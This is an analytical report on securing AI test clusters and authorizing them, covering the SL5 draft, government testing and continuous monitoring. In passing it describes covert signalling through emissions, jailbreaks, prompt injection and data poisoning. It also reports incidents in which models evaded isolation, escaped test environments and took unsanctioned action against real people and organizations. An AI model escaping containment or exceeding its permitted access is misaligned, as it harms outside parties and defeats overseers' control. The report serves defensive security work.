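Any machine that can reach protected information must be in a "red zone" that meets the applicable part of the construction standard for US intelligence facilities. How much of the standard applies depends on whether the lab is guarding only against the theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage, autonomous models and the theft of research ideas. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell with shielding that keeps radio signals in, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through vestibules with interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Racks in the enclaves need extra shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power, partly because an advanced model might communicate covertly by varying a machine's emissions. The company's own security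 chief or site security manager approves the finished zone, and the Task Force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

This rule would end remote work for researchers. Under the draft, they could log in to the example cluster only from laptops inside a red zone, and they would have to leave the zone to join a video call. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, an essay about giving outside auditors access to models, discusses the less strict option of hardened laptops that can do little except connect to the company's research tools. That would be a reasonable compromise for a lab that doesn't expect an attacker with $1 billion.

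Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees at level one to custodians of the weights at level five. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. It rescreens level one staff every 18 months and custodians every 13. Higher levels also carry more obligations. Level three staff report foreign contacts, level four staff give notice of travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

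The scheme allows only custodians to be in a red zone without an escort, and it requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Every workstation on the protected network is in a red zone, so all 60 researchers in the example cluster, including those who only score transcripts, would need either custodian status or an escort all day. That defeats much of the purpose of having five levels. A later version could let people at lower levels work unescorted in rooms that contain workstations but no servers.

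Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, since a company can search only the records it can lawfully access. They leave open whether the government has to help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Two smaller open questions are how to screen people who aren't US citizens and how far privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois restrict monitoring. The citizenship question may be the hardest in practice. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that labs depend on many foreign technical staff they can't replace, though the estimates of their number were informal, and that US clearance processes are too slow for the industry. The think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, which could be one way to involve the government.

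Normally, an attacker who takes over an accelerator's host, the server that controls it, may be able to read the accelerator's memory. The draft's hardware requirements call for the accelerator itself to control what the host can read. Data arrives encrypted, the chip decrypts it internally, and the results leave encrypted. Chips also encrypt the traffic between them. Each chip uses a built-in key to prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware.

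The accelerator must also check the signature on every program it runs, down to the small routines that do the arithmetic. Signature checks alone aren't enough, because an attacker who controls the host could copy data out by running approved routines in an order that nobody intended. One possible remedy is a chip that accepts only approved sequences. Another is to merge the routines into larger ones that engineers have checked for leaks. Both would slow down a researcher trying a new kind of layer, since the new routine would need the same checks.

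Commercial chips still had gaps when Thiergart and colleagues wrote. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation and code checks depended on a protected area in the host's processor, and vendors' threat models excluded physical attacks. Labs need to request the missing features years ahead, before the manufacturer finalizes the chip's design. A lab that already owns 512 accelerators can't add these features, so it would have to protect its existing hosts more carefully or buy new hardware.

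Researchers on a closed network still need public datasets and software. Everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools look for poisoned training data and other content meant to compromise a model, and quarantine anything suspicious. A person then reviews all or a sample of the quarantined material. The lab records which version of the detector checked each file so that it can rescan files when detectors improve. A researcher who finds a useful dataset would have to wait before using it, and the draft sets no limit on that wait.

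This screening has to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but testers bring jailbreaks into a test cluster on purpose. The draft has no exception for these imports. The lab would need a separate, labeled route for hostile test material, with a person approving each batch and no onward path to the training network.

The Task Force concedes that current detectors aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers, and says it's an open question whether they ever will be. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, considers prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) unfixable, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. A lab should therefore assume that some hostile content will get through and restrict what the model can do after reading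 it.

### What the gap analysis adds

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published its gap analysis in February 2026, a month before the SL5 draft. It compared existing standards with the needs of a data center that a single company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were meant for, but that nobody designed them for AI training. Like the Task Force, it recommends an overlay on SP 800-53, starting from the high baseline. Both are also concerned about state-backed attackers, insiders, chip firmware and radio emissions.

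Some of its findings expose weaknesses in the SL5 draft. Ordinary defenses inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a network, but in a training cluster most traffic flows between servers, in volumes that inspection devices may not be able to handle. Encryption between chips stops eavesdroppers but doesn't help defenders see what is happening. They would have to watch for trouble elsewhere, such as in the job scheduler's records or the amount of data leaving the enclave.

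The foundation also worries about the management network, because an attacker who gets into it can reach the whole cluster. It recommends treating this network as the most privileged and isolating it. By contrast, none of the SL5 draft's 43 controls is devoted to it. Accelerators that block access by their hosts would limit the damage, but labs can't fully rely on them yet. For the example cluster, isolating the management network is probably more urgent than shielding the racks.

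Checkpoints are another weak point. Engineers save these copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure, but a thief could steal any one of them. A test cluster also produces checkpoints whenever researchers fine-tune a model to reduce its safeguards. Ten checkpoints of the example model would fill 20 terabytes, and each would be as sensitive as the original. The foundation recommends protecting checkpoint storage as strictly as other highly privileged systems. A lab that tests models should also delete the copies it no longer needs.

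The analysis calls for a common vocabulary for incidents such as stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints, and for written plans to handle them. Without a plan, a manager may hesitate to stop a large cluster because doing so wastes expensive computing time. However, the foundation studied only training. It expected the problem to become far more complicated when inference was included, and inference is most of what a test cluster does.

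### The Australian guidance on testing

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on November 12, 2026, is entirely about testing. It is for organizations that assess models' hacking abilities or try out models for cyber defense. It concentrates on riskier tests, in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced its safeguards. That description fits the example cluster almost exactly. Its main intended readers are the senior leaders who authorize such tests.

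ASD warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage risk, so a test also needs barriers that work even if the model ignores an instruction such as "stay inside the test environment". ASD puts these barriers in what it calls the testing harness, which is the tools, monitoring, workflows and other infrastructure people use to run and control a test.

The guidance begins with threat modeling, in which testers work out how an agent (a model that can act through tools) could misuse each of its tools, permissions and network connections. In the example cluster, an agent in the sandbox might be able to download packages from the library of vetted software. Testers would check whether it could also upload a package that other researchers would later install. If it could, the lab should make the connection read-only. Threat modeling costs little and doesn't require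 new hardware.

ASD also recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. If a test needs access to a database for 40 minutes, the harness could issue a key that works for an hour and opens only that database. If the agent copies the key into a file and a thief finds it the next day, the key will have expired. A permanent password would still work, and the lab would have to find every place the agent had put it. If every agent has its own identity, staff can revoke one agent's access without interrupting the rest. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a law firm's summary of an earlier US and Australian guide, lists distinct identities among the recommended practices.

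Operators should also run drills to check that they can isolate a system or stop a test in an emergency. A drill might show that the stop command ends the job but leaves a sandbox running, or that only one of six administrators knows the procedure. ASD's last key action is to fix the weaknesses that incidents and tests reveal.

Labs had good reason to want this advice by November. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models with reduced safeguards that got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took unsanctioned action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access and a review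 of test design. ASD advised similar measures six weeks later. AISI resumed most testing after the first phase of the work, so such controls are compatible with at least some dangerous-capability research.

### How the documents fit together

The Task Force, the foundation and ASD agree that operators should isolate whatever could do the most damage and prepare for their first defenses to fail. The bandwidth limit is supposed to work even against an undetected theft, the foundation wants plans for long recoveries, and ASD wants practiced shutdowns. None of them tested its recommendations against real attackers, so their agreement again rests on expert judgment. It is still some evidence that the advice is sound, because they started from different dangers.

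What each leaves out is mostly a result of its scope:

| Document | Main danger | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Theft or sabotage by a leading state | Measures specific to misaligned models; most controls that a lab could add quickly |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Attacks on a training data center | Inference and shared data centers |
| ASD | An agent that exceeds its task in a cyber test | Production systems |

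A lab can use the Australian advice to fill the largest gap in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues allow models to run unreviewed experiments in confined machines, but say little about how to confine those machines beyond limiting privileges. ASD's threat modeling, short-lived credentials and shutdown drills apply there. Although ASD wrote for cyber tests, most of the steps would work as well for an agent that plans biology experiments. The steps won't keep a foreign intelligence service away from the weights, so the lab also needs the enclave.

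### Whether researchers could work this way

The main objection to a standard like SL5 is that research would stop. Thiergart made much of the case in 2025, saying that the strict division of information in most US classified programs would reduce productivity prohibitively and that few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data center in the desert. It was even unclear whether inference could continue at SL5. In a forum discussion in January 2026, luiscosio, who helped design the sensitivity levels, described prototypes that let people query a model only over very narrow channels, and conceded that they weren't meant to be practical for current models.

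The draft's answer is to apply the strictest rules only where the weights are. Red zones can be in San Francisco, connected to a distant data center, so nobody has to move to the desert. How well the rest of the answer works depends on the task:

| Task | Where it would run | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the model's answers | Wider network | Having to work in a secure room |
| Running code that the model wrote | Confined machine in the wider network | Little, once the machine exists |
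| Debugging new test software | Wider network, using a less dangerous model | Little, until the software moves to the enclave |
| Fine-tuning to reduce safeguards | Weight enclave | Testing and signing each new program |
| Studying the model's internals | Weight enclave | Signing, and a tight limit on what can leave |
| Using a new public dataset | Staging area first | Screening, and human review if a tool flags it |

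The two-zone design looks workable for a team that mostly runs established tests and scores the results, but it is much harder on people who modify the model or study how it works. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a script in an afternoon. If testing and signing took two hours per version, the same work would take 40 hours. The researcher could cut the wait to six hours by finding most of the mistakes on a smaller model in the wider network and sending only three versions to the enclave. This fails when a bug appears only in the large model, as bugs in memory use often do.

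Reviewers could also sign a general program once and let researchers change its settings. That would save a lot of time, but every adjustable setting weakens the signature's guarantee. For instance, a program that lets the user choose any output file might let the user write out the weights.

So the objection is partly right. The enclave is tolerable for much of the work, and the bandwidth limit barely affects people who work with text. The room and staffing rules are harder to accept because they are the same in both zones, so a researcher who never touches the weights gets almost no relief from them. The draft contains no measurements of how much these controls would slow research. The Task Force could get some by timing researchers as they do real work in the mock data centers.

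The Task Force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it isn't asking them to work this way today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, gives the window as three to six months. A lab can therefore prepare the buildings and chips and put off the restrictions, which makes the cost easier to justify. But the institute expects that, on the current path, labs will automate AI research before they reach SL5. Six months is also a short time to move 60 people to signed code and secure rooms if none of them has ever worked that way. A lab that wants the option should have at least one team use an enclave well before it needs one.

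## Who approves the environment: cases from government testing, labs and other industries

Before a team starts work in an enclave, someone has to decide whether it is secure enough to use. An authorizing official makes that decision for a classified government system and can refuse approval, while an AI lab's own cluster is normally approved by an employee of the lab. Several outside bodies now examine labs and their models, but none of those discussed here can stop a lab from running a test cluster.

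The cases differ in which risk is being accepted, who accepts it, what evidence that person sees, how independent they are of the team that wants the system, and whether they can say no. Approving a test environment means judging that nobody will steal the model from it and that the model won't get out, while approving a release means judging that customers can use the model without causing serious harm. A reviewer can be very good at assessing one of these risks without ever assessing the other.

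### The nuclear agency's tests of Claude

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude would share dangerous nuclear information. Its staff red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by trying to make the models' safeguards fail. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

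Anthropic used an existing cloud run by its partner Amazon Web Services, which the government had already authorized for Top Secret work, so it didn't have to build its own facility. The building, guards, network and cleared administrators had already passed their assessments, and Claude could inherit those controls. Officials mainly had to assess the new parts, which were the model, the software that ran it and the testers' accounts. A lab starting with an empty building would first have needed construction, inspections and security clearances.

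In return, Anthropic could see much less of the tests. A weapons expert's question can itself reveal classified information, so staff without clearances can't read the prompts or the answers. Anthropic presumably also had to leave a copy of the weights on machines it didn't control, and to pass each new version through the cloud's import checks.

Anthropic later described how little information it and the agency could share. After a year of red teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the lab's staff could read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. Because the agency couldn't hand over its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, they tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. With real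 users, it wrongly flagged some conversations, such as those about news from the Middle East. The result was useful, but a researcher on the lab's own cluster can read a strange answer, change the prompt and try again the same afternoon.

Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. Neither its account nor Axios' specifies the authorizing official, the conditions of the approval, how long approval took or whether the testers had a version with reduced safeguards. The case shows that a frontier model can run in a Top Secret cloud, but a lab can't use it to estimate the cost or delay of doing the same.

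The government could have kept Claude out of the cloud, but it had no similar power over the model's release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet a month before the tests began.

The Commerce Department's testing worked in much the same way. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models for national security risks before release. Two months later, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The institute's agreements were voluntary, so it could report a danger, but each company still decided whether to release its model.

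### The voluntary federal review of 2026

President Trump set up a more formal review with an executive order on June 2, 2026. Under the order, security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first trusted partners get the model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official saying the framework was finished by its deadline, around the start of August.

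The government asked for less than it first considered. PPC Land reports that a May draft had a 90-day window, and that Trump delayed signing after the industry objected. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed version.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the review because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. This would bring the review closer to an authorization, in which one person assesses the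 system and another decides. It would also add time, but the federation doesn't estimate how much.

For a test cluster, the larger gap is that the agencies measure what the model can do, whereas an authorizing official would ask where the lab keeps it and who can reach it. The federal review also starts late, since a lab may have run the model with reduced safeguards for months before it plans any release, and it most needs a secure cluster during those months. A developer could cooperate fully with the review and still do all its own testing on a badly protected network.

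### Labs that approve themselves

In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or the site security manager accredits each secure zone. These people probably know the site better than any outsider, and they can act quickly. But the chief security officer is usually also responsible for building the zone, and NIST doesn't let system owners authorize their own systems. The site security manager is senior enough to refuse to certify a badly fitted door, but would find it much harder to tell the head of research that a model can't be tested this month. The draft also leaves the lab to add its own assessment and authorization paperwork, without which nobody could check the decision later.

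OpenAI has gone further on documentation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now and doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

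The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"), sets out the procedure in detail. Most parts of an authorization package have a rough counterpart:

| Authorization package | Counterpart in OpenAI's guidelines | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | Documentation on alignment training, containment and live monitoring | Covers the model's behavior as well as the system's security |
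| Assessment report | A dissent report by another team member, which the training team must answer | The dissenter is a colleague; in government the authorizing official chooses the assessor |
| Remediation plan | A plan to pause all affected training if a new flaw undermines the argument | Aimed at new flaws more than at a dated list of old ones |
| Decision letter | Review by senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run | No single person signs for the remaining risk |

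Two parts of this are better than ordinary federal practice. A dissent report requires someone to look for flaws in the argument, while an assessor who works through a list of controls may never ask whether they are sufficient together. A safety case for the example cluster would have to include the claim that the model's code can't reach the weights, and the dissenter could challenge that claim directly. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so a tired or reluctant manager doesn't have to make the decision.

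The weak point is the choice of reviewers. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president, so an approver's own department may want the run. The senior leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case, and their performance reviews are supposed to reflect it. In government terms, this makes the system owner accountable.

Three vetoes also provide less protection than they seem to if the reviewers depend on one another. Suppose each reviewer would catch half of all dangerous runs. If they judge independently, only one dangerous run in eight gets past all three. If they all rely on the same document and none wants to cause a delay, the figure could be close to one in two. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article and so rather weak evidence, describes a reorganization at OpenAI in the summer of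 2026 that put the safety teams under an executive who reports to the chief research officer. If OpenAI still works that way, the head of safety has to be willing to block a project that matters to their boss.

Dissent also needs protection. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write to the company's oversight bodies after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff, where Wang had helped lead the safety case program. They argue that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If even some colleagues reacted this way, the company will get milder dissent reports than it needs.

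OpenAI wrote the guidelines for training runs, so it is unclear how they apply to test clusters, though OpenAI does want tamper-proof records of what agents do during evaluations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its published policy on catastrophic risks, covers models deployed outside the company and only "in some cases" those used inside it. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff. A model with reduced safeguards may never leave research, and so never undergo that review. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* had already suggested that safety cases could inform internal deployment decisions, and a lab could write one for the cluster without waiting for a new framework.

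### Outside reviewers without a veto

On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

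If an authorizing official approves a system because its model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the approval should lapse when a more capable model arrives. The official could include this condition in the decision letter for the example cluster.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving reviewers access to the raw material, since even an independent reader of the published report alone would have come away with too favorable an impression. But METR could only publish its opinion, and Anthropic remained free to ignore it.

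More outside review is planned. In late September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced that each company would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31.

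The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* includes controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is close to what a test cluster has to guarantee, so an auditor would have grounds to inspect one. The timetable is odd, though, because the companies will hire auditors a month before their minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts without a standard may help the client write one and then check the client against it.

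| Case | Who accepts the risk | Evidence | Independence from the lab | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in a Top Secret cloud | A government official for the cloud; Anthropic for the release | The cloud's earlier assessments | High for the cloud | Over entry to the cloud |
| Federal review of 2026 | The developer | Classified hacking benchmark | High | None |
| SL5 secure zone | The company's security chief or site security manager | A construction standard | None | Yes |
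| OpenAI training run | Several senior leaders | Safety documentation and a dissent report | None | Yes, for each leader |
| METR's review | Anthropic | The risk report and some unpublished examples | Fairly high | None |
| Auditors under the accord | The company | Still open | The company hires them | None announced |

When the decision concerns a lab's own systems, everyone with a veto works for the lab. Self-approval has a mostly discouraging record in other industries; a better record might have made this arrangement tolerable.

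### What happened in other industries

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared how US industries enforce security rules. They count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, the power grid, payment cards, defense contractors and government cloud services. They also reviewed earlier research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mostly about where labs need help.

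In the most relevant cases, organizations vouched for their own security and audits later found gaps. In the early years of the health privacy law HIPAA, regulators relied mainly on self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Department of Defense contractors also attested to their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and poor management of known vulnerabilities. Many contractors now have to pass an independent assessment to win a contract.

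Neither example transfers perfectly to AI labs. Many health care providers are small businesses without a security team, whereas a frontier lab can hire excellent security staff. Some of the failures probably came from ignorance, which is less of a problem for a lab. But the defense contractors had signed contracts with specific requirements and still didn't meet them, so it seems unwise to assume a lab's private attestation would be much more accurate.

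Nuclear power comes closest to the authorization model. An operator needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must report events that could compromise security. The commission concentrates its inspections on plants where these events are repeated or serious. It is independent, can check the evidence it sees and can refuse a license.

Chemical facilities had more freedom. The government set 18 security goals for high-risk sites, each site wrote its own plan for meeting them, and officials reviewed the plan. This suits sites that differ a lot. For example, a university building that stores dangerous chemicals needs good locks more than a fence around the campus. AI clusters also differ a lot, so the approach is attractive for them. But the department in charge did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and it lost the power to enforce the rules when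 its legal authority expired in 2023.

Outside checks can fail as well. Researchers tested the scanning tools that certify companies handling payment cards and found that some missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates. HIPAA's regulator was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million organizations. The federal cloud program couldn't keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it hadn't authorized. The power grid's industry body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it, and the body asked Congress for authority to impose penalties. The White House accord resembles that voluntary scheme.

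From all this, Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent verification and real enforcement. They sketched four options for AI and rated the security each would achieve:

| Option | Security achieved | How far it spares the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | Low |
| Authorization for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
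| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | High |

To sell to the government, a company would need a security plan, an outside assessor, an authorization and regular renewal. This is nearly the same as the federal process for cloud services. The requirements would apply only to companies that want government business.

These ratings are judgments, because Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regimes protect best. Their evidence shows that audits uncover noncompliance, but not that audited companies suffer fewer break-ins. They also spoke to relatively few current lab employees, and some federal experts declined to take part during the change of administration. They looked mostly at the United States, and political bargaining shaped the regimes they studied. The finding about self-certification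 is the best supported because it rests on audits of actual organizations.

### Cautious officials and lax ones

An independent official with a veto can still make bad decisions if they have the wrong incentives. Suppose a series of experiments on the example cluster is worth $10 million to the lab and adds a 1 percent chance of a theft that would cause $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the official should approve. An official who gets the blame for a theft and no credit for research will refuse anyway. Carroll's account of military officials who aren't held accountable for speed fits this pattern.

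Now suppose the chance of theft is 5 percent, which makes the expected loss $25 million. The official should refuse, but one whose bonus depends on research output will probably approve. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a similar case. Two employees warned top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays an Axios report from November in which staff at both companies accused managers of putting the race ahead of safety. These complaints are consistent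 with one another, though they come from employees who may not see everything their managers weigh.

Bonus schemes inside the company also can't solve the problem that arises if the lab would bear only part of the loss. If it would bear only $100 million of the $500 million, then at a 5 percent chance its expected loss is $5 million. An official who served the company's interests perfectly would approve, and the public would carry most of the risk. Mitch and colleagues give this as the reason for government rules on nuclear and chemical sites.

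A lab that judges the official on both security and speed should measure security by the quality of the official's decisions, because breaches are too rare to be a good measure. An official whose approvals carry a 5 percent risk of a breach each year has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one, and will look both safe and fast. Once a year, a few experienced outsiders could decide a sample of old authorization packages again without knowing the original verdicts. If they would have refused a third of the packages the official approved, the board would learn of the problem long before a theft.

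Giving the official a deadline, such as 15 working days after receiving a complete package, is simpler and would help with excessive caution. The owner shouldn't get automatic approval when time runs out, because an overloaded official would then approve cases that nobody had read. A late decision should go to the official's superior. Carroll also complains that officials have no budget for the controls they demand. A fund that the official manages could pay for extra controls. An official who can spend $2 million on either radio shielding or better logging has to think about which reduces risk more.

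Giving more reviewers a veto can reduce lax approvals, but it also blocks more acceptable requests. If three reviewers each wrongly block one acceptable request in ten, independently of one another, together they block about 27 percent of acceptable requests. One accountable official with good advisers is probably better for routine decisions. Extra vetoes make more sense for rare steps that can't be undone, such as moving weights to a new site.

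An outside assessor can supply better evidence, although the payment card scanners show that somebody has to test the assessor too. A lab could quietly plant five weaknesses in the cluster, such as an old account that still works, and count how many the assessor reports. An assessor hired by the research team has a reason to please it, so the official should choose the assessor and pay for the work from a separate budget.

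Pressure from a chief executive is the hardest to resist, because a chief executive can overrule almost anyone. Forbidding this outright may not be realistic, but the lab can require an executive who overrules the official to sign the decision letter in the official's place, accept the risk by name, and send a copy to the board's independent committee the same day. Under this rule, an executive in the case that the New York Times reported would have had to put the answer to the two employees in a document that the board would read. That might have changed nothing, but the board would at least have known about the warning before the models escaped.

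### An official for the example cluster

For the example cluster, the research lead is the system owner. The authorizing official could be a senior executive outside both research and security who reports to an independent board committee, and only that committee could remove the official. The official still needs enough technical knowledge to understand the authorization package. Government practice also suggests that the official should have some stake in getting the system, which an executive with no interest in research would lack. Part of the official's annual review should therefore depend on how well researchers think the process works, as long as the research lead doesn't write that part alone.

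A smaller lab without a suitable executive could appoint a retired government authorizing official for two days a week. That is probably enough for one cluster, provided someone with delegated authority can shut it down on the other days.

The official still works for the company, so someone outside it should also assess the risk to the public. A lab could adapt the Department of Defense's rule for high-risk systems by having its outside auditor record agreement or disagreement before the official approves any cluster that holds a frontier model with reduced safeguards. The auditor wouldn't have a veto, but the official would have to sign the same document as any written objection, and investigators could read that objection after a theft.

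## Monitoring after approval: program rules and audit findings

Even an independent authorizing official with good evidence approves a system only as it was when the assessor looked at it. Carroll quotes Katie Arrington, a former acting chief information officer of the Department of Defense, as saying of the authorization to operate, "Everything is like a snapshot in time, it's a static moment." Continuous monitoring is supposed to fix this through ongoing checks that controls still work and that changes haven't raised the risk. Carroll dates the formal requirement to 2014 and calls it one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework. A lab can borrow the federal rules fairly easily, but getting people to act on what the monitoring finds is harder.

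### Why an approval goes out of date

In an ordinary system, software changes fastest. Vendors release new versions, and researchers find flaws in old ones that looked safe during the assessment. An authorization package can be wrong before anyone signs it. In Carroll's hypothetical case, the documents match the system when the program manager submits them but may not by the time the official gets to them. Assessments inherited from a cloud provider also become outdated, because nobody updates the copies in the package when the provider is assessed again.

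Staff change more slowly. If a fifth of the example cluster's 60 researchers left each year, about 31 of the original group would remain after three years, the longest authorization period Carroll describes. Attackers also learn new techniques during that time.

A lab also has to deal with changes in the model. If it loads a new version every week, 156 versions will run under a single three-year authorization. The assessor might have tested the sandbox with a version that couldn't write a working exploit. A version that arrives a year later may escape the same sandbox, even though every setting still matches the security plan. In federal systems, a control usually weakens because somebody changed the system or learned something new about it, but in a test cluster it can also weaken because the model it contains has become more capable.

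### The classic cycle: FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the federal cloud program, has the best-known version of the classic monitoring cycle. Each month, a cloud provider scans its operating systems, databases and web applications for known flaws. It adds the findings to its remediation plan and sends the updated plan and an inventory of its machines to the agencies that use the service. Under the program's established deadlines, the provider has 30 days from discovery to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

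Once a year, an independent assessor runs a penetration test and checks a sample of the controls. The sample always includes a core set, and the other controls rotate so that the assessor checks every control within three years. The agency's authorizing official reads the results and decides whether the risk is still acceptable. A provider that keeps missing its deadlines first gets a closer review, then has to write a corrective action plan, and can eventually lose its authorization.

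Rotation saves a lot of work but leaves long gaps between tests. A control that breaks the day after its test may stay broken for almost three years, and one that breaks at a random time will go unnoticed for 18 months on average. If a program checks the same control every week, the average falls to three and a half days. A lab should therefore automate the checks a program can do, such as checking the list of machines allowed to connect to the weight storage, and keep the yearly sample for those that need a person, such as checking whether administrators follow the two-person rule.

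The 30-day deadline is too slow for the worst flaws, and FedRAMP began testing a replacement in 2025. Under the replacement, providers rank each flaw by whether an attacker could realistically exploit it, whether the attacker could reach it from the internet, and how much harm would follow. Providers should act on the most dangerous flaws within days.

For an AI test cluster, this ranking should also consider whether an attacker could reach a flaw from inside a sandbox. Model-written code already runs inside the example cluster's container, so a flaw in the container software may be exposed even though the cluster has no route to the internet. If an attacker could reach the flaw from a sandbox, the lab should stop running model-written code until engineers have fixed it, rather than schedule the fix for next month.

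### Continuous authorization

The Department of Defense took a different approach with continuous authorization, which relies on live evidence instead of an expiry date. Under the conditions it set in February 2022, the people running the system must monitor its controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks in real time, and build their software with an approved design for DevSecOps, which makes automated security checks part of writing and releasing code.

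Suppose a programmer changes 20 lines of code. An automated pipeline scans the new code, checks the outside packages it uses against lists of known flaws, and runs the tests. If the results stay within limits the authorizing official set in advance, the change goes live without a new authorization package. Sensors then monitor its behavior, and the official can see the current state of the system at any time. If the risk goes above the limit, the team fixes the problem or the official withdraws the authorization.

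The department's 2024 evaluation criteria specify the evidence a team must show to meet the three conditions. They cover teams that build software in such pipelines, so they are a poor guide for a system made up mostly of bought hardware. The system must also already have an ordinary authorization. Similarly, Carroll says that nearly all advertised successes such as the "ATO in a day" come from programs that had already paid for the automation and had a working relationship with their official.

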